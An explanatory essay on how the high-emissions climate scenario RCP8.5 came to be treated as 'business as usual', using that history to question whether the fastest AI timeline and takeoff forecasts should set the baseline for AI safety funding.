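# RCP8.5 as a default baseline, and whether the fastest AI forecasts should be the baseline for safety funding

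## What is the difference between a scenario, a forecast and a baseline?

RCP8.5 is a scenario of very high greenhouse gas emissions, the highest of four that climate researchers published in 2011. Many later studies treated it as the future to expect if governments did nothing about climate change, though its creators had not intended that use. Funders of AI safety (research and policy work to keep advanced AI from doing serious harm) may be making a similar mistake if they base their plans on the forecasts in which powerful AI arrives soonest and improves fastest.

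Whether RCP8.5 and the fastest AI forecasts are comparable depends partly on what "scenario", "forecast" and "baseline" mean. Climate researchers and AI forecasters both describe the future, and people use those descriptions for quite different purposes, often without saying which.

### One future, several uses

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the UN body that reviews climate research for governments. Its glossary, *Annex I* (2022), defines a scenario as a plausible description of how the future may develop, based on a consistent set of assumptions about matters such as prices and technological change. Scenarios are "neither predictions nor forecasts", according to the same entry, and a scenario has no probability unless someone assigns it one.

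A forecast states what somebody expects to happen, with a probability or a range. A projection falls between a scenario and a forecast. It gives the warming that would follow if emissions took a particular path. Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, calculates about 2.9°C of warming in 2100 if climate policies stay frozen at their 2025 level. One can accept that number and still think policies are very unlikely to stay frozen for 75 years.

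A baseline is the future against which someone compares a policy or a plan. It need not be likely. For example, researchers who study how much of today's warming humans have caused sometimes use a baseline in which people never emitted any greenhouse gases. More often, a climate baseline is a future without further climate policy, and the IPCC (2014) described such baselines as "counterfactual constructions". Once policy has changed the world, we can only estimate the baseline, as Skeptical Science's *On the death of RCP8.5* points out.

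A "business as usual" baseline, as the IPCC defines it, assumes that governments add no policies to those already in place and that social and economic development follows recent trends. In ordinary English, the phrase also means "what will happen if nobody does anything unusual", so readers easily mistake it for a forecast. Climate researchers now use the term less than they did.

A worst case is the bad end of the range of futures someone thinks worth considering. One can nearly always imagine something worse, so the phrase means little until its user says where the range ends. *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026), which describes the newest set of climate scenarios, limits the range to plausible futures, meaning those whose likelihood is not negligible. It sets no numerical threshold and calls plausibility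 a subjective judgement.

A planning baseline is the future an organisation assumes by default when it sets budgets and priorities. It is often unwritten, so outsiders have to infer it from what the organisation funds and how soon it wants results.

Suppose a family has an old car, and consider the statement "the car dies next winter". It is a scenario if the parents use it to talk through how they would get to work, and a forecast if a mechanic puts the chance at 30%. It may be the baseline if they are considering an expensive repair and want to know what they would gain from it. The repair then looks like a bargain, because they credit it with saving the car. They may call the same future business as usual, meaning that they go on driving and servicing the car as they do now. It is a worst case if it is the most costly outcome they think worth preparing for. If they cancel the summer holiday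 and start saving for a new car, it has become their planning baseline, however likely they think it is.

The description is the same in each case, but the family may draw different conclusions from it. If the chance of a breakdown is 30%, the car will probably survive the winter, so a baseline in which it dies overstates the value of the repair, because seven times out of ten the repair saves nothing that winter. Some savings still make sense, since someone in the family might lose a job without the car. So the neighbour can't tell from the savings account alone whether the parents expect the breakdown or are only insuring against it. The same difficulty comes up with funders.

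Van Vuuren and colleagues carefully distinguish these uses. In their High scenario, governments roll back climate policy and emissions rise as high as the designers find plausible. They state that this scenario is neither business as usual nor the no-policy reference for the other scenarios. Their Medium scenario, which freezes policies as of 2025, is a benchmark, and they warn against reading it as the "most likely" one. They give none of their seven scenarios a probability because that would take subjective judgements on which researchers do not widely agree, though they expect the scenarios at the edges to be less likely than those in the middle. Hausfather notes that they also dropped the older kind of baseline, a world with no climate policy at all.

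### Who makes the climate scenarios

The number in "RCP8.5" is a radiative forcing in watts per square metre, not a temperature. Radiative forcing is the change in the balance between the energy that enters the Earth system and the energy that leaves it. Extra greenhouse gas lets less heat escape, which makes the forcing positive and warms the planet. RCP stands for "representative concentration pathway", and each pathway is called representative because it is only one of many that would lead to the same forcing.

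Several groups of researchers work on a scenario before it reaches a policymaker. Energy and economics researchers enter assumptions about population, economic growth, the cost of technologies and climate policy into an integrated assessment model, a computer model that links the economy, energy use and land use to emissions. The model produces a path of emissions, usually to 2100. Climate modellers feed that path, or the gas concentrations that follow from it, into much larger models of the atmosphere, oceans, ice and land to project temperatures and rainfall. Other researchers then use those projections to study harvests, floods or deaths from heat.

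The middle step needs coordination. Climate models give different results even with identical inputs, so modelling groups have to run the same experiments to compare them. The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP) has organised this in rounds since 1995, and more than 50 modelling centres took part in the sixth, CMIP6. Within the project, a group called ScenarioMIP chooses the emission scenarios for each round. Climate models need so much computing time that the centres can run only a handful of the thousands of published emission paths, and anyone who later wants climate data has to choose from that handful. RCP8.5 was the highest scenario in CMIP5. Its successor, SSP5-8.5, which has similar forcing but different economic assumptions, was the highest in CMIP6. For CMIP7, Van Vuuren and colleagues judged emissions at that level implausible.

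The IPCC comes last, assessing published research. Its 2013 report drew on CMIP5 and its 2021 report on CMIP6. It does not own the scenarios and, as it said in a statement of 20 May 2026, "does not conduct its own research, run models or make measurements". President Trump had prompted the statement a few days earlier by writing that the UN's top climate committee had admitted that its RCP8.5 projections were wrong. McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026), in *Factcheck*, answered that the IPCC had neither made the scenario nor published anything calling it wrong, and that emission scenarios are not predictions. Van Vuuren told them that ScenarioMIP had consulted the IPCC on the new scenarios but gave its input the same weight as any other review comment.

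A scenario, unlike a forecast, is not wrong just because the events it describes do not happen. But its assumptions can be implausible, and if people use it as a forecast, that forecast can be wrong.

### Timelines and takeoff

AI forecasters mostly attach probabilities to their forecasts, and they forecast two things, timelines and takeoff speed. A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. Takeoff speed is how quickly AI improves after it can do most AI research itself. In a fast takeoff, AI goes from that point to superintelligence in months or a few years.

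The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) covers both timelines and takeoff. Its timeline includes the date of the Automated Coder, the milestone at which AI has fully automated coding and a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AI. Its takeoff runs from automated AI research to superintelligence, which is AI much better than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, predicts only timelines. METR's model does not separate software engineering skill from research taste, the judgement about which experiments are worth running. In the AI Futures Project's model, superhuman research taste is what speeds up progress during takeoff.

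A forecast can combine an early date with a slow takeoff, or a late date with a fast one. For example, one forecaster might expect AI to take over most AI research in 2028 and reach superintelligence in 2036, while another expects the same two events in 2038 and 2039. If the first is right, safety researchers have very little time to prepare but then eight years to study powerful systems and correct mistakes. If the second is right, they have more than a decade to prepare but only about one year to react. A grant that makes sense in one case could be nearly useless in the other.

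OpenAI's 2023 post *Planning for AGI and beyond* used a two-by-two matrix of possibilities, with artificial general intelligence arriving soon or late and takeoff being slow or fast. According to the post, many people at the company thought short timelines with a slow takeoff were the safest combination, partly because shorter timelines seemed more likely to lead to a slower takeoff. Timelines and takeoff speed are therefore separate quantities, but they may be related. Short timelines could also make a fast takeoff more likely. If AI masters research early because research turns out to be easier than people thought, the steps after that might go quickly too.

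The fastest AI forecasts require both an early arrival and a fast takeoff. Someone who gives the early arrival a 30% chance and the fast takeoff a 40% chance should give the combination 12% if the two are independent. If they are positively correlated, the combined probability is higher, but it can't exceed 30%.

### The most likely date and the date with even odds

A forecast of when AI will arrive usually spreads probability over many years. Most of the probability falls in the nearer years, with a long tail into later ones, because AI cannot arrive before today but could arrive decades later than expected.

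With a shape like this, "the expected date" can mean several things. The mode is the most likely date, at the peak of the curve. The median is the date with half the probability before it and half after. The mean is the average of all possible dates, weighted by probability, and a few very late possibilities can make it much later. The median is also called the 50th percentile, and the 10th percentile is the date by which the event has a 10% chance of having happened.

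In a symmetrical bell curve the mode, median and mean coincide. A common choice for waiting times is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve, and there they come apart. Suppose a forecaster gives a median of 4 years and a standard deviation of 0.8 on the (natural) log scale. One standard deviation then multiplies or divides the waiting time by e^0.8, about 2.2, which puts roughly two-thirds of the probability between 1.8 and 8.9 years. The other two measures follow from standard formulas:

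- mode = 4 × e^(−0.8²) = 4 × e^(−0.64) ≈ 2.1 years
- mean = 4 × e^(0.8²/2) = 4 × e^(0.32) ≈ 5.5 years

If the clock starts at the beginning of 2027, the same forecast gives these dates:

| Measure | Waiting time | Date | Chance of arrival by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 1.4 years | mid-2028 | 10% |
| Mode | 2.1 years | early 2029 | 21% |
| Median | 4 years | start of 2031 | 50% |
| Mean | 5.5 years | mid-2032 | 66% |
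| 90th percentile | 11.2 years | early 2038 | 90% |

A person who holds this forecast can truthfully call early 2029 the most likely date while thinking there is a 79% chance that AI comes later. Even the whole of 2029, the most likely calendar year, gets only about 17%. This difference between the most likely date (the mode) and the median matters when reading *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's well-known scenario, because its title year was closer to its authors' mode than to their medians.

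The gap also grows with uncertainty. If the median stays at 4 years but the log standard deviation rises from 0.8 to 1.2, the mode falls to about 0.9 years and the mean rises to 8.2. The "most likely date" is then more than a year earlier, even though the forecaster has become less sure and the even-odds date hasn't moved. Two people who quote different dates may therefore agree, because one may be quoting the mode and the other the median or mean.

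Climate researchers also use percentiles to rank scenarios. Hausfather (2019), in *The high-emissions 'RCP8.5' global warming scenario*, reports that RCP8.5 was at around the 90th percentile of the no-policy baselines available when its makers chose it, meaning that about nine in ten of them had a lower forcing. Nobody had weighted these scenarios by probability, so the rank does not mean that the world has a one-in-ten chance of following RCP8.5, with or without climate policy.

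## What did RCP8.5 assume, and what was it made for?

Researchers chose RCP8.5 and the three lower pathways in 2007 because climate modellers quickly needed a few scenarios that were far enough apart to compare. The researchers were not trying to predict future emissions.

### Why there were four pathways

Until then the IPCC had commissioned its own emission scenarios, in sets published in 1990, 1992 and 2000. Energy researchers passed each set to climate modellers, who passed their results to those who study harvests or floods, so each group had to wait for the one before it. Moss, Edmonds and colleagues described how slow this was in their 2010 paper, *The next generation of scenarios for climate change research and assessment*. Work on the 2000 set began in 1997, and the IPCC could not assess a fairly complete body of research based on it until 2007. By then climate modellers had newer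 models, so the 2007 IPCC report combined new climate projections with impact studies that relied on old ones.

In 2006 the IPCC decided to leave new scenarios to the research community. The following year it backed "decoupling" climate modelling from the work on emissions, to give climate modellers "a quick start". Researchers would now start with radiative forcing, the step between emissions and warming. They would choose a few forcing pathways for the climate models to run, while energy and economics researchers wrote new scenarios of population, economic growth and technology that could lead to the same forcing. The two sets of work would be combined later.

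Climate modellers could accept this because their models don't use a scenario's economic assumptions. A model of the atmosphere gives the same result whether a given amount of carbon dioxide came from many poor people or a few rich ones. *Scenarios, schmenarios…* (2026), on the climate scientists' blog RealClimate, explains that modellers mainly need a low, a middle and a high scenario, and that the reasons behind each one are "a secondary concern".

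More than 130 people met in the Dutch town of Noordwijkerhout in September 2007 to discuss which pathways to use. *The representative concentration pathways* (Van Vuuren, Edmonds and colleagues, 2011) sets out the criteria. The pathways had to come from published scenarios and cover the full range of them, with and without climate policy. Their forcing levels had to be about 2 watts per square metre apart, so that the climate models would give distinguishable results. The number of pathways also had to be even, because people offered three or five scenarios tend to take the middle one as the best estimate.

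The reviewers considered 324 scenarios, of which only a few dozen met the criteria (Moss and colleagues count 32, van Vuuren and colleagues 37). They took one from each of four modelling teams:

| Pathway | Forcing | Greenhouse gas emissions compared with the literature |
|---|---|---|
| RCP2.6 | peaks near 3, then falls to 2.6 by 2100 | very low, with strict climate policy |
| RCP4.5 | levels off at 4.5 | medium to low, with climate policy |
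| RCP6.0 | levels off at 6 | high for a world with climate policy, medium for one without |
| RCP8.5 | reaches 8.5 in 2100 and is still rising | high, even for a world without climate policy |

The economic stories came out about five years late, in 2017, according to Hausfather. Until then, the official data for RCP8.5 and the other RCPs covered greenhouse gases, air pollutants and land use, some of it down to half a degree of latitude and longitude, but not the population and income assumptions behind them. Van Vuuren and colleagues left those out because each team had made its own, and they did not fit together as a set.

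### How the scenario gets to such high emissions

RCP8.5 had its own storyline, which Riahi, Rao and colleagues (2011) describe in *RCP 8.5*. They worked at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria and took most of the storyline from A2r, a scenario that Riahi and two colleagues had published in 2007. A2r was a revision of A2, so RCP8.5 rests on a late-1990s storyline from the IPCC's 2000 set. For RCP8.5, the team updated the starting point to 2005, revised the near-term energy trends and added more detailed maps of pollution and land use. With few exceptions, they kept A2r's assumptions about population, economy, resources and technology.

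In that storyline the world is divided. Regions try to be self-sufficient, they trade little energy or technology, and poor countries hardly catch up with rich ones. A standard formula, the Kaya identity, shows how such a world could have very high emissions:

emissions = population × income per person × energy per unit of income × emissions per unit of energy

**Population** reaches 12 billion in 2100.

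**Income per person** grows slowly, to about $20,000 a year in 2100 (in 2005 dollars), well below the median of the scenarios published at the time. With 12 billion people, that makes a world economy of around $250 trillion. This total was in the middle of the published range, so unusually fast economic growth does not explain the high emissions.

**Energy per unit of income**, or energy intensity, falls by 0.5% a year, compared with about 1% a year between 1940 and 2000. At 0.5% a year, a dollar of output in 2100 would take 61% of the energy it took in 2000, rather than about 37% at 1% a year, so an economy of the same size would need about 65% more energy. Demand for primary energy (the energy in coal, oil, sunlight and other sources before conversion into electricity or petrol) almost triples over the century, compared with roughly doubling in the other three pathways.

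**Emissions per unit of energy** hardly fall, because fossil fuels stay cheaper than the alternatives. Riahi and colleagues assumed that renewables have learning rates below 10%, meaning that their cost falls by less than 10% each time total installed capacity doubles. At a 10% learning rate, ten doublings (a thousandfold increase in capacity) would cut the cost by about 65%, compared with about 89% at a 20% rate. Fossil fuel technologies, by contrast, improve significantly in the scenario, with more efficient coal plants and new ways of processing coal. The team's energy model calculates the cheapest system that meets demand, and under these assumptions that system burns a lot of coal.

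The scenario's assumptions about oil raise emissions further. Easily accessible oil and gas become scarce, and their prices about double by the middle of the century. Cars and lorries still need liquid fuel, so producers turn to tar sands and oil shale and also make fuel from coal. One method is to heat coal with steam and oxygen to produce carbon monoxide and hydrogen, then use a catalyst to turn these gases into liquid hydrocarbons. The conversion wastes much of the coal's energy, so a litre of this fuel causes considerably more emissions than a litre of ordinary diesel unless the producer captures the carbon dioxide.

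In RCP8.5, coal fuels power stations and is also made into liquid fuels that replace some of the world's oil. This helps to explain how coal use can grow so much even though nuclear power and biomass supply a large part of the electricity after 2050. Whether anyone could mine that much coal became one of the main disputes about the scenario.

In RCP8.5, annual greenhouse gas emissions triple between 2000 and 2100, to about 120 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. Carbon dioxide from energy accounts for about three-quarters of the increase. Most of the rest is nitrous oxide and methane from the farming that feeds 12 billion people.

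"No policy" here means no *climate* policy. The team assumed that governments would fully enforce the air pollution laws they already had or were planning, and would tighten them as people grew richer. Sulphur dioxide emissions therefore fall by about a quarter between 2000 and 2030, while carbon dioxide emissions rise.

### Five, six or ten times as much coal

Accounts of RCP8.5 differ on whether coal use increases fivefold, sixfold or almost tenfold, mostly because they use different base years.

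Riahi and colleagues wrote that coal use would increase "almost 10 fold by 2100", and their charts of the energy system begin in 2000. In 2019 Hausfather wrote of 6.5 times as much coal as "today", next to a chart that showed 2010 as the current level. World coal use grew by about half between 2000 and 2010, mostly because of China, so a nine- to tenfold increase from 2000 is an increase of about 6 to 6.7 times from 2010. By the early 2020s coal use was roughly two-thirds above its 2000 level. Measured from then, a ninefold increase becomes about 5.4, which is easily rounded to five.

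Hausfather's figure also covers both RCP8.5 and SSP5-8.5, which come from different models, so we shouldn't expect an exact match. But people who say "five times" and people who say "ten times" may well mean the same amount of coal in 2100.

### A high scenario or business as usual?

The researchers who developed the four pathways said they were not predictions. Moss and colleagues called them "neither forecasts nor policy recommendations", and van Vuuren and colleagues wrote in 2011 that "no likelihood or preference is attached" to any of them.

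Both papers place RCP8.5 at the 90th percentile of scenarios without climate policy, but Moss and colleagues rank it by carbon dioxide emissions from energy and industry, and van Vuuren and colleagues by its forcing in 2100. Van Vuuren and colleagues add that about 40 published scenarios had a similar forcing, so RCP8.5 was not a one-off result from a single model. But most scenarios without climate policy ended the century with carbon dioxide emissions close to those of RCP6.0. The 2011 overview describes RCP6.0 as a "medium baseline" and RCP8.5 as a "high baseline".

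RCP8.5 was the only one of the four RCPs whose underlying scenario had no climate policy. Many no-policy runs reached the same forcing as RCP6.0, but the particular model run behind RCP6.0 included climate policy. Moss and colleagues warned against using RCP8.5 as the no-policy reference for the other three, because its population, economy and technology differed from theirs. The difference in damage between RCP8.5 and RCP4.5 therefore combines the effect of climate policy with the effects of different models and partly different social, economic and technological assumptions.

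Some of the confusion about RCP8.5 comes from how its makers described it, not only from careless users. Riahi and colleagues call it "a relatively conservative business as usual case" in the body of their paper and "a high-emission business as usual scenario" in the conclusions. Both descriptions compare it with the rest of the literature, and an energy modeller would probably have understood that it was a high-emission scenario among many possible ones without climate policy. "Conservative" seems to mean that the team were cautious about technological progress, but a reader from another field could easily think it meant that emissions were on the low side, when they were high.

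Riahi was also an author of the overview that attached no likelihood to any pathway. The overview and the RCP8.5 paper appeared in the same special issue, so a researcher could find support there for either reading. Riahi later told Hausfather he regretted not explaining more clearly what "business as usual" meant in the RCP8.5 paper. Van Vuuren, who was not an author of that paper, told Hausfather that the scenario "was never meant to be a business-as-usual scenario". That fits the overview as an account of what the group intended, but it doesn't fit everything its members wrote.

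Riahi and colleagues also used RCP8.5 as a baseline. They kept its story, added limits on greenhouse gas emissions and calculated the cheapest way to bring the forcing down to the levels of the other three pathways. To reach 2.6 watts per square metre, the world would have to avoid 87% of the scenario's carbon dioxide emissions over the century. Energy intensity would have to improve twice as fast as in RCP8.5, and emissions per unit of energy fall about six times as fast. This is a sound use of a baseline, because both sides of the comparison use the same model and story. The team also pointed out that the measures and their costs would have been different had they started from a world with faster technological progress. The results show what climate policy would have to do in a world like RCP8.5, rather than in the world we are likely to get.

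### The same forcing in a richer world

The five economic stories, called the shared socioeconomic pathways (SSPs), came later. In the name SSP5-8.5, the first 5 refers to the fifth story and 8.5 to the scenario's forcing in 2100.

SSP5-8.5 reaches the same forcing as RCP8.5 with nearly opposite assumptions about population and income. In RCP8.5, people remain fairly poor and use energy inefficiently. In SSP5-8.5, according to Hausfather, population peaks around 2050 and falls to roughly its 2019 level by 2100, while the economy grows very fast. There are far fewer people than in RCP8.5, but they are rich and their economy runs on fossil fuels. The two scenarios also come from different energy models, and SSP5-8.5 has about 20% higher carbon dioxide emissions at the end of the century but lower emissions of other greenhouse gases.

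Doubting that the world will ever have 12 billion people is therefore no reason to doubt SSP5-8.5. An objection to the coal assumption is more serious, because both RCP8.5 and SSP5-8.5 depend on a huge expansion of coal use.

Van Vuuren argued to Hausfather that few routes lead to a forcing of 8.5, even though these two are so different. Several factors have to push emissions up together, such as heavy coal use combined with either a large population or fast economic growth. A forcing of 6 to 7 can come from medium values of everything, or from a high value of one factor and a low value of another. Similarly, six of the 36 possible throws of a pair of dice add up to seven, and only one adds up to twelve.

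The work on the SSPs supports this. The modelling teams ran all five stories without climate policy, and only the fifth could produce emissions high enough for 8.5. The middle-of-the-road story, SSP2, ended at about 6.5 in its main version and no higher than 7.3 in any model.

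## How did RCP8.5 become the default scenario?

The 2011 overview of the four pathways showed that RCP8.5 was near the top of the published range. Researchers still came to use it more than any other pathway, and many called it business as usual. The heavy use and the label need separate explanations, because a scientist can run a very high scenario regularly without thinking it likely.

### Counting the papers

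Most of the counts in circulation come from the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr., a long-standing critic of how researchers use the scenario, and his co-author Justin Ritchie. Their *How Climate Scenarios Lost Touch With Reality* (2021) used Google Scholar to count papers published between the start of 2020 and mid-June 2021. Pielke's *The Unstoppable Momentum of Outdated Science* (2024) gave running totals. Liebreich's *RCP 8.5 is officially bollox* (2026) reported a separate Google Scholar count.

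| Papers published | Count | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2020 | almost 17,000 using RCP8.5 | Pielke |
| January 2020 to mid-June 2021 | almost 7,200 using RCP8.5, nearly 1,500 using SSP5-8.5 | Pielke and Ritchie |
| Up to early 2024 | more than 45,000 using RCP8.5 | Pielke |
| Up to 2026 | 105,000 mentioning RCP8.5 | Liebreich |

These totals can't all come from the same kind of search. For the total to rise from 45,000 to 105,000 in a little over two years, researchers would have had to publish more than 70 such papers a day. In *How Climate Science Lost Its Way on Scenarios*, Pielke (2026) puts the current rate at about 30 a day, even counting papers on SSP5-8.5.

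A bigger problem is that a search for a term can't separate studies that treat RCP8.5 as the expected future from those that treat it as a worst case or criticize it. Pielke and Ritchie's own articles are presumably among the hits. Gavin Schmidt, who directs NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, and his colleague Peter Jacobs made this objection in one of three letters replying to the article, published together as *Climate Scenarios and Reality* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2021). They wrote that judging research by which scenarios it mentions is like judging an article's honesty by how often it uses the word "integrity".

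RCP8.5's share of mentions is a little more informative than its total, since the number of climate papers has grown anyway. By Pielke's count, RCP8.5 accounted for about a third of all mentions of the RCPs in the IPCC's Fifth Assessment Report, more than half in the US National Climate Assessment of 2018, and nearly 60% in the IPCC's special report on the ocean and the world's ice. If authors had mentioned the four pathways equally often, each would have had a 25% share. But authors who compare only two pathways will mention each about half the time, so a share of 50% or 60% may reflect little more than the choice to compare two pathways instead of four.

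Estimates of how often researchers used the label are rougher still. Hausfather wrote in 2019 that "hundreds of different papers" had called RCP8.5 business as usual. Liebreich thinks perhaps most of the 105,000 papers use the scenario inappropriately, but he did not count how many do. Reading a random sample and noting how each paper described the scenario would be more informative than any of these totals.

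### Three reports and their labels

The IPCC described RCP8.5 more carefully than its critics suggest. The *Climate Change 2014 Synthesis Report Summary for Policymakers* (2014), part of the Fifth Assessment Report, calls RCP8.5 "one scenario with very high GHG [greenhouse gas] emissions" and places futures without additional climate efforts between RCP6.0 and RCP8.5. In the glossary, the IPCC noted that the term "business as usual" had "fallen out of favour".

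Pielke and Ritchie nevertheless accuse the IPCC of labelling RCP8.5 the single business-as-usual scenario of the four. As evidence, Pielke's *How Could the IPCC Make an Error this Large?* reproduces a chart from the same assessment. The chart compares the four pathways with the no-policy scenarios that the IPCC had collected, and only RCP8.5 lies inside their range. The summary's text described RCP8.5 as the upper end of a range, so the accusation is wrong about the wording. But it is a reasonable reading of the chart, which gave the impression that only RCP8.5 could represent a world without climate policy.

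Pielke's *Neither Desirable, nor Possible* also argues that the IPCC's range of baselines shifted upwards during drafting. The IPCC wrote in its 2012 draft that virtually all baselines exceeded a forcing of 5 watts per square metre, and in its 2013 draft that most exceeded 6. Both statements could be true of the same set of scenarios, so they are weak evidence of a shift. The contrast with the IPCC's 2000 set is clearer, because its 40 no-policy scenarios ranged upwards from about 4.5.

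The 2018 US National Climate Assessment compared RCP8.5 with RCP4.5. Federal agencies labelled RCP8.5 a "higher" scenario, a word that the White House quoted in a 2025 order criticising the agencies, as McSweeney and colleagues report. The label is neutral, and Schmidt and Jacobs pointed out that the assessment did not use the term "business as usual". But the assessment also prominently claimed that current emissions were tracking RCP8.5, which encourages readers to treat it as a forecast. Glen Peters, a climate policy researcher in Norway, told Hausfather that such a match means little: "All scenarios will look like they are on track in the early years". This is because modellers start them all from the same base year.

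The third report came from Risky Business, a campaign to persuade American companies that climate change threatened them. Tom Steyer, Michael Bloomberg and Henry Paulson each gave the campaign $500,000. The 2014 report called RCP8.5 "the closest to a business-as-usual trajectory" (quoted in Heins, *Climate Cooking*) and built its economic analysis around it. Of the four available pathways, RCP8.5 was the closest in assuming no climate policy, but RCP6.0's emissions were closer to those of most no-policy scenarios. The report also presented policy as a way of moving from one RCP to another, which the pathways' designers had warned against.

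Only the Risky Business report called RCP8.5 "business as usual" in the passages that critics cite. Readers of the two official reports could infer that it was from a chart or from a remark about current emissions.

### Why researchers ran it so often

Climate models produce their own weather, so two runs with identical greenhouse gases will differ by chance. Researchers call the effect of the gases the signal and these random differences the noise. A larger forcing makes the signal easier to detect.

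Suppose a region's average rainfall varies between runs with a standard deviation of 5%. In a single run, a high scenario that changes rainfall by 10% produces a signal twice as large as the noise, while a moderate scenario that changes it by 5% produces a signal equal to the noise. Averaging several runs reduces the noise only by the square root of their number, so a researcher needs four runs of the moderate scenario to match one run of the high scenario. When a model takes months of supercomputer time to run, that is a strong reason to choose the high scenario.

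Critics and defenders of RCP8.5 agree on this motive, which is good evidence for it. Pielke and Ritchie quote the scenario developers, who wanted "a good signal-to-noise ratio for evaluating the climate response". Kate Marvel, a climate scientist at Columbia University and NASA, wrote in Issues in Science and Technology that she used RCP8.5 to study what happens as the Earth passes successive temperature thresholds, not because she thought it was our future. For the IPCC's 2021 report, researchers averaged results from different models when each reached a given level of warming. According to Schmidt's 2026 post on RealClimate, SSP5-8.5 was the only scenario in which enough models reached 3°C and 4°C.

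None of this explains the label. Climate modellers also run experiments in which carbon dioxide suddenly quadruples, and nobody calls those business as usual.

Researchers also kept using RCP8.5 so that they could compare results. A group that runs the same scenario as its predecessors can tell whether a new result comes from the new model or from different emissions. Very high scenarios had long been available. Pielke and Ritchie note that the IPCC's 1990 business-as-usual scenario ended the century with greenhouse gas concentrations above 1,200 parts per million of carbon dioxide equivalent, and that SSP5-8.5, developed about three decades later, ended it at about 1,200. The designers of CMIP6 knew that only a narrow set of assumptions led to SSP5-8.5 when they made it a top-priority scenario. Pielke attributes their choice to a wish for continuity, and Hausfather lists consistency with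 CMIP5 among the reasons for using the scenario.

The business-as-usual label spread in much the same way. In their sixth assessment, IPCC authors wrote that high-end scenarios such as RCP8.5 were not typical business-as-usual projections and "should therefore not be presented as such". Pielke lists ten passages from the same assessment in which other authors presented RCP8.5 as business as usual. The IPCC summarises published research, and by then a decade of papers had used the label. The ten passages are probably the best direct evidence that authors repeated what earlier authors had written.

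Scenarios are also slow to replace. Schmidt and Jacobs say that energy and economics researchers, mostly unfunded volunteers, need years to prepare the inputs for a new round, and climate modellers need another couple of years to run them. Only then can researchers who study crops or floods start their work. The scenarios take over from observed data in 2005 for CMIP5, 2014 for CMIP6 and 2023 for CMIP7, so each set had to last about nine years. Schmidt called this "way too long" in his RealClimate post and thought annual updates were possible if funders made them a priority. Pielke points out that the International Energy Agency already updates its scenarios every year.

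Delay explains why scientists were still publishing with RCP8.5 long after many of them had begun to doubt it, but not why they preferred it to the other three pathways, which were just as old.

### Why it came to mean "business as usual"

The simplest explanation for the label is that researchers needed a scenario without climate policy, and RCP8.5 was the only one among the RCPs. Every scenario in the IPCC's 2000 set was a no-policy baseline, so researchers had several to choose from. There were only four RCPs, and the three lower pathways all came from model runs with climate policy. Pielke and Hausfather, who disagree about much else, both consider this an important cause. The timing also fits, since the IPCC's 2013 and 2014 reports relied on the RCPs.

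The information needed to prevent the mistake existed. Pielke quotes the IPCC's sixth assessment as saying that, when the RCPs were published, three of the four could represent a world without climate policy, with RCP4.5 at the low end. But a researcher had to know that a forcing level differed from the model run behind it. The official data files were organised by pathway, and the names did not indicate the difference.

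Comparing pathways in pairs made the misreading easier. A team with time for only two scenarios will usually choose two that are far apart. For example, the researchers who compared ice sheet models for the IPCC's sixth assessment sensibly used RCP8.5 and RCP2.6 to bracket the possibilities. But readers who see a future with strict climate policy beside one with none naturally read them as "what happens if we act" and "what happens if we don't". Pielke and Ritchie (2020), in *Systemic Misuse of Scenarios in Climate Research and Assessment*, count such comparisons among the main symptoms of misuse, because the pathways came from different models with different assumptions about society. The evidence that pairing caused the label is circumstantial, based on the high shares in reports that used pairs and on cases such as Risky Business.

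Poor communication between energy modellers and climate modellers is a better-supported explanation, since some of the people involved have admitted it. Riahi, for example, regrets his wording. Peters told Hausfather that only "a vanishingly small number" of modellers on either side understood why the RCPs and SSPs existed. Pielke quotes a participant in the scenario work who complained that people did not realise the RCPs could "start a life of their own".

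Energy researchers sometimes objected. Climate scientists had reported in a widely cited paper that emissions grew faster between 2000 and 2004 than in the most fossil-heavy IPCC scenario. In 2010, 18 scenario experts replied in a letter to *Nature* that current emissions were still within the range the scenarios covered. Their reply was about the level of emissions, not the four-year growth the paper had reported. Someone who remembered only the growth rate could easily conclude that the highest scenario was now the realistic one.

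In *Neither Desirable, nor Possible*, Pielke calls this episode part of a "misinformation campaign" by activist climate scientists. That is hard to reconcile with his 2026 summary of his work with Ritchie, which says no one need invoke bad faith or a conspiracy. The later view fits the evidence better. Only one of the four scenarios was an obvious no-policy case, so people who had not read the energy literature would have given it the label without a campaign. Pielke also suggests that RCP8.5 appealed to journals and press offices because it gave the most striking results. That is plausible, but he does not measure this, for example by comparing how often journals accepted papers using high and moderate scenarios.

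### Was the label accurate after all?

Chris Field, who had co-chaired the part of the Fifth Assessment Report on climate impacts, and Marcia McNutt, president of the US National Academy of Sciences, defended the label "business as usual" in their letter to Issues in Science and Technology. They wrote that researchers had long used it to describe RCP8.5 as a pathway with continued reliance on fossil fuels and no climate policies, and that this description "remains 100% accurate", even if RCP8.5 did not look like the most likely high-emissions pathway. They added that until recently it had been reasonable to expect a world without climate policy to follow RCP8.5, and argued that warnings about this future had helped bring about the policies and technologies that made it unlikely.

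Field and McNutt's defence works if "business as usual" means "some world without climate policy". RCP8.5 is such a world, and Riahi and colleagues had called it business as usual in 2011. But Field and McNutt then wrote of "a no-policy future" as "namely RCP8.5", as if there were only one, although most no-policy scenarios had lower forcing. They also conceded in the next paragraph that "business-as-usual" was "imprecise", which is hard to reconcile with the description being 100% accurate.

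Pielke later cited their letter as a sign that science had failed to correct itself, but he ended the quotation just before they admit that RCP8.5 may not be the most likely high-emissions pathway. In the same set of letters, Marvel agreed with Pielke and Ritchie that scientists should drop the "sloppy wording". Van Vuuren, who led the 2011 overview, told McSweeney and colleagues in 2026 that the label was "incorrect" and that RCP8.5 had "never been a likely outcome".

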